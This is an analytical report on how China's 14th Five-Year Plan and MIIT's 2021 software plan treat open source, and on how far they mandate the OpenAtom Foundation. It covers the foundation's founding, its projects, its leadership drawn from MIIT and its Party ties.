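# Open source in China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the software policy behind the OpenAtom Foundation

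## Five-year plans, the industry ministry and open-source foundations

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. In 2021 the Chinese government wrote support for open source into two planning documents. In March the National People's Congress (NPC), China's parliament, approved the 14th Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025, which has a short passage on open source. In November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a plan for the software industry. One of the plan's aims was to develop Chinese open-source foundations, the non-profit bodies that host open-source projects, hold their trademarks or other rights, and set rules for running them. A group of companies had already founded one, the OpenAtom Foundation (开放原子开源基金会), in June 2020.

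### How the plans fit together

China has had five-year plans since 1953. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council (the cabinet) turns them into a draft, and the National People's Congress (NPC) reviews and approves it, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The Central Committee issued its recommendations for the 14th plan in late October 2020. The text, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), has pages of priorities but no quantitative measures, which came later.

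The word "outline" (纲要) in the title of the document that the NPC approved in March 2021 is misleading. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), whose English text runs to 141 pages, notes that the government has used the same word for the longest and most authoritative published versions of earlier plans.

Under Article LXIV of this national outline, land-use plans, regional plans and "special plans" for single fields such as the digital economy must serve the outline, and provinces, cities and counties write plans at their own levels. Officials must align provincial plans with the outline before submitting them for approval. The same applies to any plan that needs the approval of the Central Committee or the State Council.

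Ministries fill in the details of the national outline with plans for individual sectors. CSET (2025) lists several, including plans for big data in November 2021, national standards in December 2021 and the technology market in September 2022. The MIIT software plan is another. Xie Shaofeng, whom Yang and Li's *万亿产业蓝图绘就* (2021) identifies as head of the ministry's information technology development department, called it the fifth five-year plan for the software industry. Xie told the trade newspaper China Electronics News (*软件和信息技术服务业迎来新的发展机遇*, 2021) that the ministry had drawn it up to meet the outline's general requirements, after field visits and consultation with companies.

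The ministry then sends its plan to the bodies expected to act on it. MIIT's *「"十四五"ソフトウェアと情報技術サービス業発展計画」の配布に関する通知* (2021), a Japanese translation of the covering notice, is dated 15 November 2021 and addressed to industry departments and telecoms regulators in every province, the relevant centrally controlled state-owned companies, and the ministry's own subordinate bodies. The ministry asked them to carry out the plan to suit their own circumstances.

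A local government can base its plan directly on the national outline without waiting for the ministry's. Chongqing issued its software plan on 18 September 2021, two months before MIIT's. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *重庆市软件产业高质量发展“十四五”规划* (2021) cites as its basis the national outline, a State Council policy on chips and software, and the city's own five-year outline, among other documents.

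### Binding and anticipated targets

Eight of the twenty headline indicators in the outline's table are "binding" (约束性), including an 18% cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP and a rise in forest cover to 24.1%. The other twelve, such as urbanisation and patents per head, are "anticipated" (预期性).

An indicator's label determines who is mainly responsible for meeting it. For binding indicators, the government names the responsible bodies, sets a schedule and commits public resources. Anticipated indicators and industrial development tasks depend mainly on companies, and the government's job is to provide favourable conditions. Xu Shaoshi, then head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, explained a similar split in the previous plan, which called the weaker kind "guiding" targets. Wang (2016) reported in *2 targets encourage green development*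 that officials have their performance re-evaluated if their ministry or region fails to complete the tasks attached to a binding target.

None of the plan's twenty indicators concerns open source. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners hoped would rise from 7.8% to 10%, but this target is anticipated rather than binding. MacroPolo's *The Post-Target Paradigm* (2021) observed that the plan also dropped the usual target for GDP growth, and that almost all its social and economic indicators carried no political mandate.

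### Why a phrase in the outline matters

A company that ignores the outline's passage on open source breaks no law. The passage matters because of its effect within the bureaucracy.

Under Article LXV, progress on the plan counts in the evaluation of departments, local leaders and individual officials. The China scholars Heilmann and Melton argue in *规划* that plans are carried out through the administrative hierarchy, but that the Party's system for evaluating its officials determines how well they work. If they are right, a line on open source without a numerical target is a rather weak instrument, because evaluators have little to measure.

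The outline's sentence on open source is stronger as a justification for spending. Central government money goes first to the major tasks and engineering projects in the outline, and listed projects get simpler approval and priority for land. General encouragement of open source is not a listed project, but a ministry or city that wants to pay for a code-hosting site or a training scheme can still cite it, and a cautious official would much prefer to have that support.

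Companies also watch the plans as a guide to where subsidies and official goodwill are likely to go. When MIIT released the software plan on 30 November 2021, shares in several software companies rose by the exchange's daily limit, and Yang and Li attributed the rally to the policy news. The ministry published two other digital plans that day, so nobody can say how much of the rally was due to the software plan.

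The overall effect of planning is disputed. In *经济发展计划体系在中国的回归*, the economist Naughton accepts that plans reach deep into the political system but is not persuaded that the growth in planning after 2003 put the economy on a better path.

A National Development Planning Law took effect on 12 March 2026, after the 14th plan had ended, and largely wrote existing practice into statute. China Policy's *Two Sessions* reports that Zhou Guangquan of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee expects the law to curb arbitrary local deviations from the national plan, which suggests that the earlier chain of command was looser in practice than on paper. The law sets no fine for missing a target. In the text reproduced in *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026), implementation is an "important reference" for judging how departments and regions have done their jobs. Officials are legally liable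 only if they abuse their power, neglect their duties or otherwise break the law.

### What MIIT does

MIIT dates from 2008 and reports to the State Council. CSIS's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* summarises its duties as making plans, policies and standards for industry. It is also involved in telecoms, internet regulation, cybersecurity and a group of universities with defence ties, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022). Its remit includes software and several research institutes. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has published a yearly white paper on open source since 2020.

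The ministry's interest in open source predates 2021. Its predecessor set up an alliance to promote Linux in 2004, and MIIT's software department started another alliance for cloud computing in 2012 (Arcesati and Meinhardt, *China's Open-Source Tech Development*, 2021). The ministry's previous software plan, for 2016–2020, included a passage on building an open-source ecosystem.

Most of MIIT's policy tools promote industry. The *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of Chinese policy for the European Commission, found substantial support for the open-source industry but no formal rules on how public bodies should buy or reuse open-source software.

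### What a foundation adds to open source

Companies usually open-source their code to gain a better-known brand, recruits who already know their tools, or outside developers who write applications for their platforms. By 2019 about 87% of Chinese companies were using open-source technology, according to survey figures that Arcesati and Meinhardt cite, but fewer than a quarter had a dedicated team and procedures for managing it.

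Most companies would rather not build products on an open-source project that a competitor owns. If a phone maker publishes its operating system as open source, the licence lets rivals copy the code. But the phone maker still owns the name, decides which changes enter the official version, and may release the next version on different terms. A rival that builds products on the system therefore relies on the phone maker's goodwill.

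An open-source foundation takes a project out of the founding company's control, at least formally. The company transfers the trademark, and sometimes other rights, to the foundation, which is a non-profit. Written rules then set out who may approve changes and how contributors gain a say in decisions. The company often keeps a lot of influence because it employs most of the people who know the code, but it can no longer withdraw the name or rewrite the rules alone.

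The Linux Foundation in the United States is the best-known example. Competing Chinese companies such as Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and JD.com help finance it and similar bodies. It also does work that no single member could do credibly. For example, *国际开源发展经验及其对我国开源创新体系建设的启示* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits it with driving an international standard for open-source licence compliance along the software supply chain.

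Long and colleagues noted in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that nearly all the world's most influential open-source foundations are registered in the United States, and most come under American law. To a Chinese policymaker, a foundation's neutrality between companies doesn't guarantee its neutrality between countries.

### The access scares of 2019 and 2020

This concern had grown sharply over the previous two years. In May 2019, after the US government restricted dealings with Huawei, Google cut the company off from parts of Android, the operating system on its phones. Android's core is open source and stayed available, but Huawei could no longer put Google's proprietary layer, including the app store, on new phones, and outside China a phone is hard to sell without that layer. Arcesati and Meinhardt loosely describe this as Huawei losing its licence for Android.

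Two months later news spread that GitHub, the American site that hosts much of the world's open-source development, had restricted developers in Iran because of US sanctions. Arcesati and Meinhardt recount that this alarmed Chinese technology companies. Their alarm is understandable, because developers in China were the second-largest national group of contributors on the site in 2020, with 9.67% of contributions against 22.7% from the United States. In June 2020 students at Chinese universities on a US blacklist lost access to MATLAB, commercial software that engineers use for calculation and simulation.

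The users in these cases lost a proprietary product or a hosting service. Nobody withdrew an open-source licence, and Arcesati and Meinhardt write that open-source technology was exempt from US export controls at the time. The fear was that Washington might tighten the rules, or that Chinese developers might keep their legal right to the code but lose the platform where they worked on it. Long and colleagues compared the situation to planting crops on someone else's land.

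MIIT responded in 2020 by inviting bids for a domestic code-hosting platform project. A consortium led by the company Open Source China won with Gitee, a site that had been running since 2013. Gitee then had just over 5 million registered users, compared with more than 56 million on GitHub.

### OpenAtom

OpenAtom was founded the same summer. Thévenet and colleagues name seven companies among its founders in June 2020: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Inspur, 360, Tencent and China Merchants Bank. Lu (2024) lists the same seven in *开源推动人工智能高速发展*. Arcesati and Meinhardt list only Huawei as the establishing company and most of the others as members, which may reflect Huawei's influence in the project more than the formal record.

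OpenAtom is legally a charity. Long and colleagues thought this was a poor fit because Chinese rules cap staff pay, benefits and administration at 10% of a foundation's annual spending, while most people who know how to run open-source projects work for internet companies that pay well.

The OpenAtom Foundation's two best-known projects are both operating systems that began at Huawei. OpenHarmony is the open-source counterpart of HarmonyOS, which Huawei developed to end its reliance on Android and which also runs on household appliances and in cars. openEuler is a Linux-based system mainly for servers. Huawei's competitors have good reason to hesitate before building on its code. In 2023 the city of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, adopted an action plan to promote both projects.

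OpenAtom opened in June 2020, four months before the Party published its proposal for the 14th plan, nine months before the national outline and seventeen months before the MIIT software plan. MIIT's official explanation of the software plan, published in China Electronics News as *《“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划》解读* (2021), lists the founding of the country's first open-source foundation among the achievements of 2016–2020. If any plan helped to bring OpenAtom about, it was more likely the ministry's earlier plan for those years, in which, as Thévenet and colleagues note, MIIT had already proposed that open-source funds be set up jointly.

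## What the national plan and the ministry's software plan say

### The national outline

The national outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要* (2021), mentions open source in two places, neither of which mentions foundations. The longer passage is in chapter 15, on the digital economy, at the end of a sentence that begins with quantum computing, neural chips and DNA storage. In it, the government commits to supporting open-source communities as a form of "innovation consortium" (创新联合体), improving intellectual property rules and the legal system for open source, and encouraging companies to open up their source code, hardware designs and application services.

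An innovation consortium is normally a group of companies that do research together, often with universities and institutes. An open-source community is looser, since its contributors may work for rival firms or for none, and they can leave when they like. The "innovation consortium" label gives officials a familiar heading for supporting such communities, but it suits projects run by a few large companies much better than projects that depend on volunteers.

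The promise on law could matter more. An open-source licence works through copyright. The author permits copying on certain conditions, and a user who ignores them loses the permission. The prospect of losing it deters nobody unless courts enforce the licence. However, the passage lists no laws to change and sets no deadline.

The last item covers more than open source. A company can open an application service, such as maps or payments, by letting other companies' programs connect to it, without publishing any code.

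The second passage is a single phrase in a table of frontier technologies in chapter 4. Under artificial intelligence, the first of the table's seven fields, the plan calls for building "open-source algorithm platforms such as deep learning frameworks" (CSET's translation). A deep learning framework is a software library that developers use to build and train neural networks. In 2021 the dominant ones were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, and Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei had each published a Chinese alternative. Arcesati and Meinhardt report that Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, was said to have more than 1.9 million developers. So the planners were endorsing work that large companies had already begun. The entries for the other six fields, which range from quantum information to polar exploration, do not mention open source.

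The two passages also serve different aims. Chapter 4 is in the outline's part on innovation, which opens by making technological self-reliance (科技自立自强) a strategic support for national development. Self-reliance here means the ability to develop and supply key technologies at home. Chapter 15 is about growth in the digital economy. Neither passage argues that open source would make China more self-reliant.

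### Was this the first mention?

At least one Chinese five-year plan used the term "open source" before March 2021, which accounts of Chinese open source usually give as the date it first appeared in a national five-year plan. That date may well be correct for the outlines that the National People's Congress approves.

Arcesati and Meinhardt's list of official support for open source starts in December 2014, when MIIT officials backed OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud services, and promoted it to state-owned companies. The list also includes the informatization plan for 2016–2020, in which the State Council encouraged research units devoted to open source. That plan came out in December 2016, a month before MIIT's previous software plan, which is also listed and has a passage on an open-source ecosystem. In another listed plan, from April 2020, the National Development and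 Reform Commission and the internet regulator stressed the value of open-source communities to industry. Elsewhere, Arcesati and Meinhardt mention the national AI plan of 2017, which favoured open-source innovation.

Their list does not include the previous national outline, from 2016. This fits the claim of a first mention but is weak evidence for it, because they listed only the documents they considered key. Even their entry for the 14th plan is incomplete, since it includes the phrase about AI but leaves out the longer passage in chapter 15.

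The policy of supporting open source was at least six years old by March 2021, when it first appeared in the national five-year plan. Ministries and provinces must align their own plans with that document.

### MIIT's diagnosis

MIIT began drafting its software plan in April 2020, according to the official explanation in China Electronics News. That was eleven months before the NPC approved the outline and two months before OpenAtom opened. The drafters began incorporating the outline's requirements in April 2021, and they consulted 19 other departments and 37 local authorities. The outline may therefore have influenced the software plan's long treatment of open source less than the order of publication suggests.

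The software plan starts with a review of 2016–2020, when the industry's revenue rose from 4.28 trillion to 8.16 trillion yuan. MIIT then lists five problems. The first is the supply chain, which it calls fragile and at risk of breaking (断裂风险), with Chinese products in the middle and lower parts of the value chain. The others are gaps in core technologies, shallow use of software in other industries, companies that are small, scattered and weak, and a business environment in which hardware is valued over software. MIIT does not mention the United States or export controls, or specify which supplies might stop, but its readers would have understood the concern from the events of 2019 and 2020.

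Open source is not among the five problems, but in the explanation the ministry said more frankly that the domestic open-source ecosystem was still at an early stage, with a weak base, too little command of the underlying technology, little open-source culture and a need for more policy support. Command of the technology is the difficult one, because a company can have a legal right to every line of an operating system and still employ nobody who could maintain it alone.

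### Why MIIT wanted open source

MIIT gives open source its own heading among four trends that it expects to shape the industry. Its main evidence, given without a source, is that 97% of the world's software developers and 99% of the world's companies use open-source software. In the explanation, MIIT says nearly 90% of companies, apparently in China, use open-source technology. It adds that most basic software (such as operating systems and databases), industrial software and new platform software builds on open source, and it compares open-source code to a library of standard parts.

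These figures show that open source is used everywhere, but not who controls it. A company counts as a user if it runs one open-source database, so a country could score 99% even if all its companies relied on projects led from abroad. MIIT treats the figures as a sign of opportunity and writes that open source has created a new track for industrial competition, but they could equally be a sign of dependence on foreign projects.

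One of the plan's four basic principles is "secure and controllable" (安全可控), meaning that technology should be safe to use and free from outsiders' control. MIIT pairs it with "open and cooperative" but places open-source software under a different principle, about building an ecosystem, whose slogan is that good software comes from use. The plan does not explain how code that anyone may copy and change could also be controllable.

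### Which targets can anyone measure?

MIIT set two numerical targets for open source for 2025: two or three communities with international influence, and more than ten high-quality projects. Whether these targets are met depends mostly on what counts as international influence or high quality, and MIIT defined neither in the plan. Some of its other targets are much easier to check.

| Target for 2025 | Figure | How to check it |
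|---|---|---|
| Internationally influential open-source communities | 2–3 | Needs a definition of influence |
| High-quality open-source projects | More than 10 | Needs a definition of quality |
| Domestic open-source foundations | None | No target to check |
| Code-hosting platforms | None | No target to check |
| Software revenue of companies above the official size threshold | Over 14 trillion yuan | Industry statistics |
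| National standards in key areas, 2021–2025 | 125 | Count the standards |
| Companies with core revenue of at least 10 billion yuan | More than 100 | Company accounts |

The explanation repeats the target for communities but omits the one for projects. MIIT may have omitted it to save space, though the explanation does include the target of 20 software parks.

Soon after the plan came out, Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, picked six candidates for international influence. One was OpenResty, which routes web traffic and dates from 2011. It already had users such as Target and Lyft, and Xu thought it already had global influence. Another was the database TiDB, whose users included Square and Shopee. Xu, who had worked for TiDB's maker for two years, thought it arguably had some global influence too. The target is loose enough that, on Xu's reading, China was close to meeting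 it before MIIT set it.

A stricter test might measure how many developers abroad help write the code, or whether foreign companies would struggle without it. Xu dismissed the usual public numbers, such as the stars users give projects on GitHub, as mostly vanity metrics. Outsiders could have audited MIIT's target only if the ministry had chosen such a test in advance.

### "Domestic" foundations

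The clause on foundations comes under the last of the plan's five main tasks, in a paragraph about making the domestic open-source ecosystem flourish. MIIT's wording is 大力发展国内开源基金会等开源组织, roughly "vigorously develop domestic open-source foundations and other open-source organisations".

MIIT uses the adjective 国内 ("domestic"), which means only that the foundation is inside the country and can include a charity set up by private companies. It did not use 国家级 ("national-level"), which would suggest a body with official rank. Chinese nouns have no plural ending, so the phrase could mean one foundation or several, and the English translation "foundations" is more specific than the original. The word 等 ("and others") also makes foundations one example of a wider group.

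MIIT's plan does not name OpenAtom either. It refers to the foundation only in its review of 2016–2020, as the first domestic open-source foundation. In its explanation, the ministry writes of building "high-level" (高水平) foundations but does not define the term.

The rest of the paragraph covers rules for governing open-source software, open-source culture, code-hosting platforms, projects in key fields, communities and skilled people. At the end, MIIT says it wants more exchange with international open-source organisations and more influence for Chinese companies in the global system. The ministry wanted domestic organisations too, but it was evidently not asking companies to leave the Linux Foundation and similar bodies.

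### Projects, communities and governance in box 7

The plan has eight boxes with more specific tasks, and the seventh is about open source. In its first item, MIIT promises to support leading companies that start basic and forward-looking projects in fields including cloud computing, AI, self-driving cars, blockchain and operating systems. This is a fairly top-down model. Many successful open-source projects began when one programmer needed a tool, but the box includes no equivalent support for individuals.

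MIIT wants developer-friendly ways to take part in open-source communities, along with training in open-source technology, standards and certification. These aims are sensible, but people are most likely to stay in a community if its maintainers answer their questions and accept their code, and a ministry can do little about either.

The item on governance is the most technical:

- Intellectual property custody (知识产权托管) is a foundation's usual work of holding a project's trademarks or other rights.
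- Maturity assessment means judging whether a piece of open-source software is reliable enough for a particular use. A bank choosing a database would find this useful.
- An intellectual property fund for open-source software is something that private investors might explore. MIIT does not explain what the fund would buy or how it would earn a return. It could, for example, acquire patents to protect projects from lawsuits.
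- New open-source licences should conform to Chinese law.

A licence written with Chinese law in mind might be easier for a Chinese court to interpret. But developers abroad prefer licences they already know, and code under one licence cannot always be combined with code under another. An unfamiliar Chinese licence could therefore make it harder for a project to gain the international influence that MIIT also wanted.

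MIIT assigns none of the governance tasks to a particular organisation. It is also vague about money. In the plan's finance section, it encourages local governments to subsidise the first uses of new software, software parks, centres for testing hardware and software together, and model software colleges. The list omits open source but ends with "and so on", so a willing city could add it. MIIT comes closest to giving an instruction in box 8, where it wants local governments to adopt policies that cultivate open-source ecosystems as part of their work on software parks.

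### Code security

One of the plan's two clauses on the risks of open-source code appears in a passage on basic components. There MIIT calls for more security testing of open-source code and for safeguarding the "supply security" (供给安全) of open-source components. The phrase could mean either that the components a company receives should be free of flaws and malicious code, or that the company should be able to keep receiving them. The reference to testing supports the first reading, and the plan's opening warning about supply chains supports the second.

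A company can find and fix many flaws by scanning the code and applying updates promptly. But if it loses access to the site where the updates appear, scanning will not help. It will need a copy of the code stored elsewhere and people who can maintain it.

In the second clause, which is among the plan's closing measures, MIIT calls for better source-code testing, vulnerability management, and control of the risks in using open-source and third-party code. It encourages outside firms to sell testing, auditing and similar services, but sets no minimum standard for users of open-source code.

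### Twenty-seven mentions or forty-three?

Xu wrote in Interconnected that MIIT's guidance uses "open source" 27 times, but the Chinese plan uses 开源 43 times in its text, headings and boxes, and once more in the table of contents. Xu probably counted the official explanation, which uses the word 27 times.

Xu's statement that the guidance mentioned OpenHarmony and no other project also supports this. The explanation mentions OpenHarmony as an example of a promising home-grown project, but the plan itself does not name any open-source project. The plan is therefore not a formal endorsement of OpenHarmony, although the ministry's software department, which wrote the explanation, clearly approved of the project.

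### The other digital plans

Three other plans from the same months come closer to linking open source with self-reliance. MIIT's *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry* (2021), released on the same day as the software plan, says that China trails the world's leaders in open-source frameworks and calls for "independent" frameworks, components and tools. The State Council's digital economy plan, *“十四五”数字经济发展规划* (2021), supports open-source communities, platforms and projects that have "independent core technology" (自主核心技术), but does not mention foundations. China Justice Observer's *China Unveils Five-Year Plan (2021-25) for Digital Economy Development* (2022) dates its issue to 12 December 2021, while SESEC, citing Xinhua, gives 12 January 2022, probably the day of publication. The Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization issued the national informatization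 plan on 28 December 2021, according to Creemers and Stanford's DigiChina project. It calls for "secure and controllable" base platforms for blockchain alongside open-source communities, but also for Chinese developers to contribute to international communities in an "orderly" way. These differences in wording could affect who gets support. Under the State Council's phrase, an official could reasonably turn down a Chinese team whose best work went into Linux, because the core technology is not Chinese. The same team would have a decent case under the software plan, since MIIT also wanted Chinese companies to gain influence in global open source.

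## How far the plans give OpenAtom a mandate

A mandate can be a legal assignment, a policy endorsement or a practical role. The plans give OpenAtom no legal assignment, because they contain no order or contract that makes it responsible for a task. They endorse domestic foundations in general as bodies that ought to do the work, and MIIT officials later endorsed OpenAtom and its code-hosting site by name. OpenAtom's practical role, meaning the work it does regardless of who asked for it, is substantial, but it began much of that work before the software plan came out.

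### No legal assignment

OpenAtom is not among the bodies that MIIT instructed, in its covering notice, to carry out the software plan. It registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs as a charity, and the Beijing Municipal Finance Bureau's *北京市2025年度取得非营利组织免税资格的单位名单（第五批）* (2026) lists it as a tax-exempt non-profit.

MIIT did help create OpenAtom, though. According to 河套网's *Shenzhen OpenAtom Open Source Technology Service Center* (2021), a page on a Shenzhen government site, the ministry began preparing the foundation with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur in June 2019. Google had cut Huawei off from parts of Android a month earlier, but the timing may be a coincidence. A ministerial meeting at MIIT approved the proposal in December 2019, and one at the Ministry of Civil Affairs followed in January 2020.

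The ministry's formal role is less clear. *OpenHarmony 2.0 运营者开放原子开源基金会发布孵化项目毕业标准 v1.0* (骑士, 2021) calls MIIT the foundation's "guidance unit" (业务指导单位). The charter of the Beijing Institute of Technology's education foundation uses a stronger term for MIIT, "supervising body" (业务主管单位). MIIT's early approval suggests that it has much the same role at OpenAtom. But a supervising body oversees a non-profit without necessarily giving it tasks. MIIT's supervision of the university's foundation, which pays for scholarships and laboratories, is not a mandate to carry out the software plan.

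State money for AtomGit, OpenAtom's code-hosting platform, comes closer to an assignment. Sun Wenlong, then OpenAtom's chair, wrote in China Electronics News in December 2023 that the foundation had developed the site with Alibaba and CSDN, a company that runs a website for programmers, with support from state-allocated funds (国拨经费). He did not give the amount or name the programme. Public money usually comes with conditions, so OpenAtom may well have had a formal duty to deliver the platform, but that duty would come from the terms of the grant and cover only AtomGit.

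### Endorsement

The software plan called for developing foundations. At the press conference for the plan, Wang Weiwei, head of MIIT's software industry division, went further and called for foundations and similar bodies to take the lead (牵头引领) in improving the rules for governing open source, China Electronics News reported. Wang did not name OpenAtom, but it was the only domestic foundation the plan alluded to, so nearly all listeners must have understood that Wang had it in mind.

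MIIT named OpenAtom in an October 2022 reply to an enquiry from the National People's Congress. Cheung (2024), in *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy*, reports that the ministry described setting up open-source foundations, starting with OpenAtom, as part of its effort to improve mobile operating systems. The ministry also wanted to encourage Huawei to speed up important open-source projects. The reply created no duties, but it shows that the ministry regarded OpenAtom as an instrument of its policy.

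### Matching tasks to activities

OpenAtom has done something about most of the open-source tasks in the software plan.

| Task in the software plan | OpenAtom's work | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting platforms | AtomGit | Close |
| Project incubation | More than 50 projects | Close, though only two have graduated |
| Training | Courses and university clubs | Close |
| Intellectual property custody | Trademark, licence and compliance services | Close |
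| Licences that fit Chinese law | Received six Mulan licences in 2026 | Partial |
| Maturity assessment | Graduation standard for its own projects | Partial |
| Code security | A security committee | Partial |
| A voice in global governance | Agreement with a European foundation | No visible effect on global rules |
| Intellectual property fund | None | No visible result |

The close fit is weak evidence that the plan directed OpenAtom's work. When MIIT began drafting the plan in April 2020, it was also helping to set up the foundation, so it probably wrote down tasks that it already expected OpenAtom to take on. OpenAtom published its standard for mature projects in June 2021, five months before the plan came out, and was already working with foreign partners that autumn.

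The OpenAtom Foundation's main work is incubating projects. A company submits its project's files and code for review, and a technical oversight committee decides whether to admit the project. By December 2023, 45 projects had passed. The foundation now reports more than 70, with over 50 in incubation or graduated.

Graduation is supposed to show that a project can continue without its founder. Under the 2021 standard, a project must be independent of any company, have core reviewers from at least three parties, and have at least three independent users running it in production. Two-thirds of the committee must vote in favour. The OpenAtom Foundation's *Open Source Projects* lists two graduates, OpenHarmony and openEuler, both former Huawei projects. The committee has discretion in applying the standard, and how independent these projects are of Huawei is debatable. One director's biography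 in the foundation's *About Us* says that the software company Chinasoft has contributed more code to OpenHarmony than any other vendor "excluding Huawei".

MIIT had already assigned **code hosting** to Gitee, and in May 2024 Cheung still described OpenHarmony as hosted there. AtomGit therefore started as a second domestic platform, while OpenHarmony, its owner's best-known project, was hosted on Gitee.

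OpenAtom received the Mulan family of six licences, each for a different use, six months after the plan period ended. Donors gave them to the foundation at its conference in Beijing on 25 June 2026, Xinhua reported. OpenAtom did not write them. Peking University and MIIT's cloud-computing alliance created the Mulan licence, according to a survey for the European Commission. The donation gave the licences a permanent custodian, but it is little evidence of how many developers use them.

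**Training** has reached many students, at least on paper. Sun wrote that by December 2023 OpenAtom's campus programme had reached more than 120 universities, with regular clubs at 60 of them and over 400 student "ambassadors". Wang Weiwei, by then deputy director of MIIT's information technology development department, spoke alongside Sun at a campus event the following month, according to the Beijing Institute of Technology's *OpenAtom Campus Tour (BIT Station) completes with success* (2024). Sun gave no figure for how many of these students later contribute code, which would be a better measure of the programme.

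For **intellectual property**, the OpenAtom Foundation's *Make a Donation to OpenAtom!* lists trademark registration, licence advice and checks on where code came from as services for projects. The OpenChain Project's *OpenHarmony Announces Third-Party Certification to ISO/IEC 5230 in Partnership with CESI* (2024) records that the China Electronics Standardisation Institute (CESI) certified in September 2024 that OpenHarmony met the international standard for licence compliance. The plan's proposed intellectual property fund has no comparable result that outsiders can check. The Shenzhen page from 2021 mentions plans to raise funds for investing in open-source projects, which is a different purpose.

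Other bodies have taken up some of the same tasks. China Policy, a consultancy, describes a national standard on the structure and compatibility of open-source licences, in force since March 2025. It also describes three standards for managing and evaluating open-source software in finance, which the central bank issued in January 2024. A bank choosing software would probably turn to the central bank's standards before OpenAtom's.

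The **global** part is the hardest to judge. In 2021 OpenAtom agreed to cooperate with the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source foundation. That October Eclipse launched Oniro, an operating system for connected devices (Harris, 2021, *Open Source Leader the Eclipse Foundation Launches Vendor-Neutral Operating System*). The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Oniro for OpenHarmony* says the collaboration aims to spread OpenHarmony around the world. That could win users abroad for OpenHarmony without giving OpenAtom any say over the rules that other projects follow. In licence compliance, OpenAtom follows rules set elsewhere, since OpenHarmony adopted a standard from a Linux Foundation project.

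The partnership has also drawn political criticism. In June 2025 Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Eclipse Foundation in a letter that HarmonyOS, even in open-source form, and its later updates could contain backdoors for espionage. Outsiders can reduce the first risk by inspecting the published code, but they would have to keep checking updates to deal with the second.

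### Who runs OpenAtom

Xie Shaofeng, who presented the software plan to the press in 2021, has chaired OpenAtom since March 2026, according to China Policy. OpenAtom's biography of Xie lists former posts at MIIT as head of the information technology development department, head of the science and technology department, and chief engineer.

The two previous chairs also came from the ministry. Sun Wenlong had worked on regulating the software industry there. Cheng Xiaoming, who took over in 2024 and is now secretary-general, had been deputy director of MIIT's general office and Party secretary of a research centre under the ministry.

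Ten of the twelve directors work for companies, and the four deputy chairs come from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Inspur. The two former officials are the chair and the secretary-general, and the chair is also the foundation's legal representative. The companies could outvote them, but a company that depends on MIIT for licences, subsidies or goodwill would hesitate to do so.

People connected to OpenAtom may also influence the ministry. Pan Yan, a deputy head of the foundation's security committee, directs the software institute at the same research centre where Cheng was Party secretary. Pan's biography on OpenAtom's site mentions work on evaluating the 14th plan and on early research for the next software plan. These overlapping roles make it difficult to say whether OpenAtom follows the plans or helps to write them.

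### Is OpenAtom independent?

Sunny Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that OpenAtom copies the language of Western foundations while serving the aims of the party-state. Cheung cites the careers of OpenAtom's chairs, as well as its staff, Party branch, charter and mission statement.

The staff figures are the most striking part of the argument but probably the weakest. According to OpenAtom's annual report for 2022, 33.3% of employees were Party members and 11.9% belonged to the Communist Youth League, the Party's youth organisation. Cheung adds these to get "over 45 percent" but does not give the number of employees. The smallest staff that fits both percentages is 42 people, with 14 in the Party and 5 in the League, and the next smallest is 84. With 42 employees, three hires could shift the combined share by several points. Cheung also doesn't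 compare the figures with those of other employers of educated people in Beijing, and membership alone doesn't show that anyone takes technical decisions on the Party's behalf.

Article 4 of OpenAtom's charter commits it to the "comprehensive leadership" of the Party and requires it to set up a Party organisation. The clause is boilerplate that OpenAtom would have had trouble leaving out, though it sounds damning to a foreign reader. Article 4 of the Beijing Institute of Technology foundation's charter makes the same commitment. Guangdong province's model charter for foundations, in force from November 2020, requires every foundation registered in the province to adopt clauses on Party leadership, socialist core values and patriotism.

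Under Shanghai's August 2025 model charter for charitable associations, a Party organisation may attend management meetings and give opinions on major decisions, large donations and dealings with foreigners. Associations with fewer than three Party members must still make arrangements for Party work, for instance by sharing a branch with another body. These provisions do not bind OpenAtom, which is a foundation in Beijing, but they suggest that a Party role could limit its independence even if all Chinese non-profits have one.

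OpenAtom's Party branch answers to the Party committee of MIIT's Talent Exchange Center, which gives the ministry a second channel into the foundation besides the former officials who run it. According to Cheung, the branch secretary held nine members' meetings and eleven study sessions in 2022. Such meetings are routine.

OpenAtom said in its 2022 filing that it wanted to give Chinese companies a stronger voice in global open-source governance, and its website now refers to enhancing China's influence. The foundation also calls itself "a neutral organization". That description is compatible with these aims if it means treating Chinese companies evenly, but hard to reconcile with them if it means not favoring China over other countries.

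There is decent evidence that OpenAtom is neutral between companies. Yash's *HarmonyOS Open Source Project doesn’t belongs to any organization* reports that when rumours spread that OpenHarmony belonged to MIIT, OpenAtom replied that a council with one representative from each member company decided major questions by majority vote. At the June 2026 conference, the donors of seven projects signed agreements with the foundation. One of the projects was Anolis, a Linux-based operating system that Alibaba has backed. Anolis competes with openEuler, and its backers would hardly have handed it over if they thought Huawei controlled OpenAtom.

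Foreign involvement is more limited. The American chipmaker Intel is a platinum donor, which requires giving at least 3 million yuan a year for three years, but it appears to be the only foreign company among the thirteen at that level and has nobody on the board. Its donation shows that it found OpenAtom useful.

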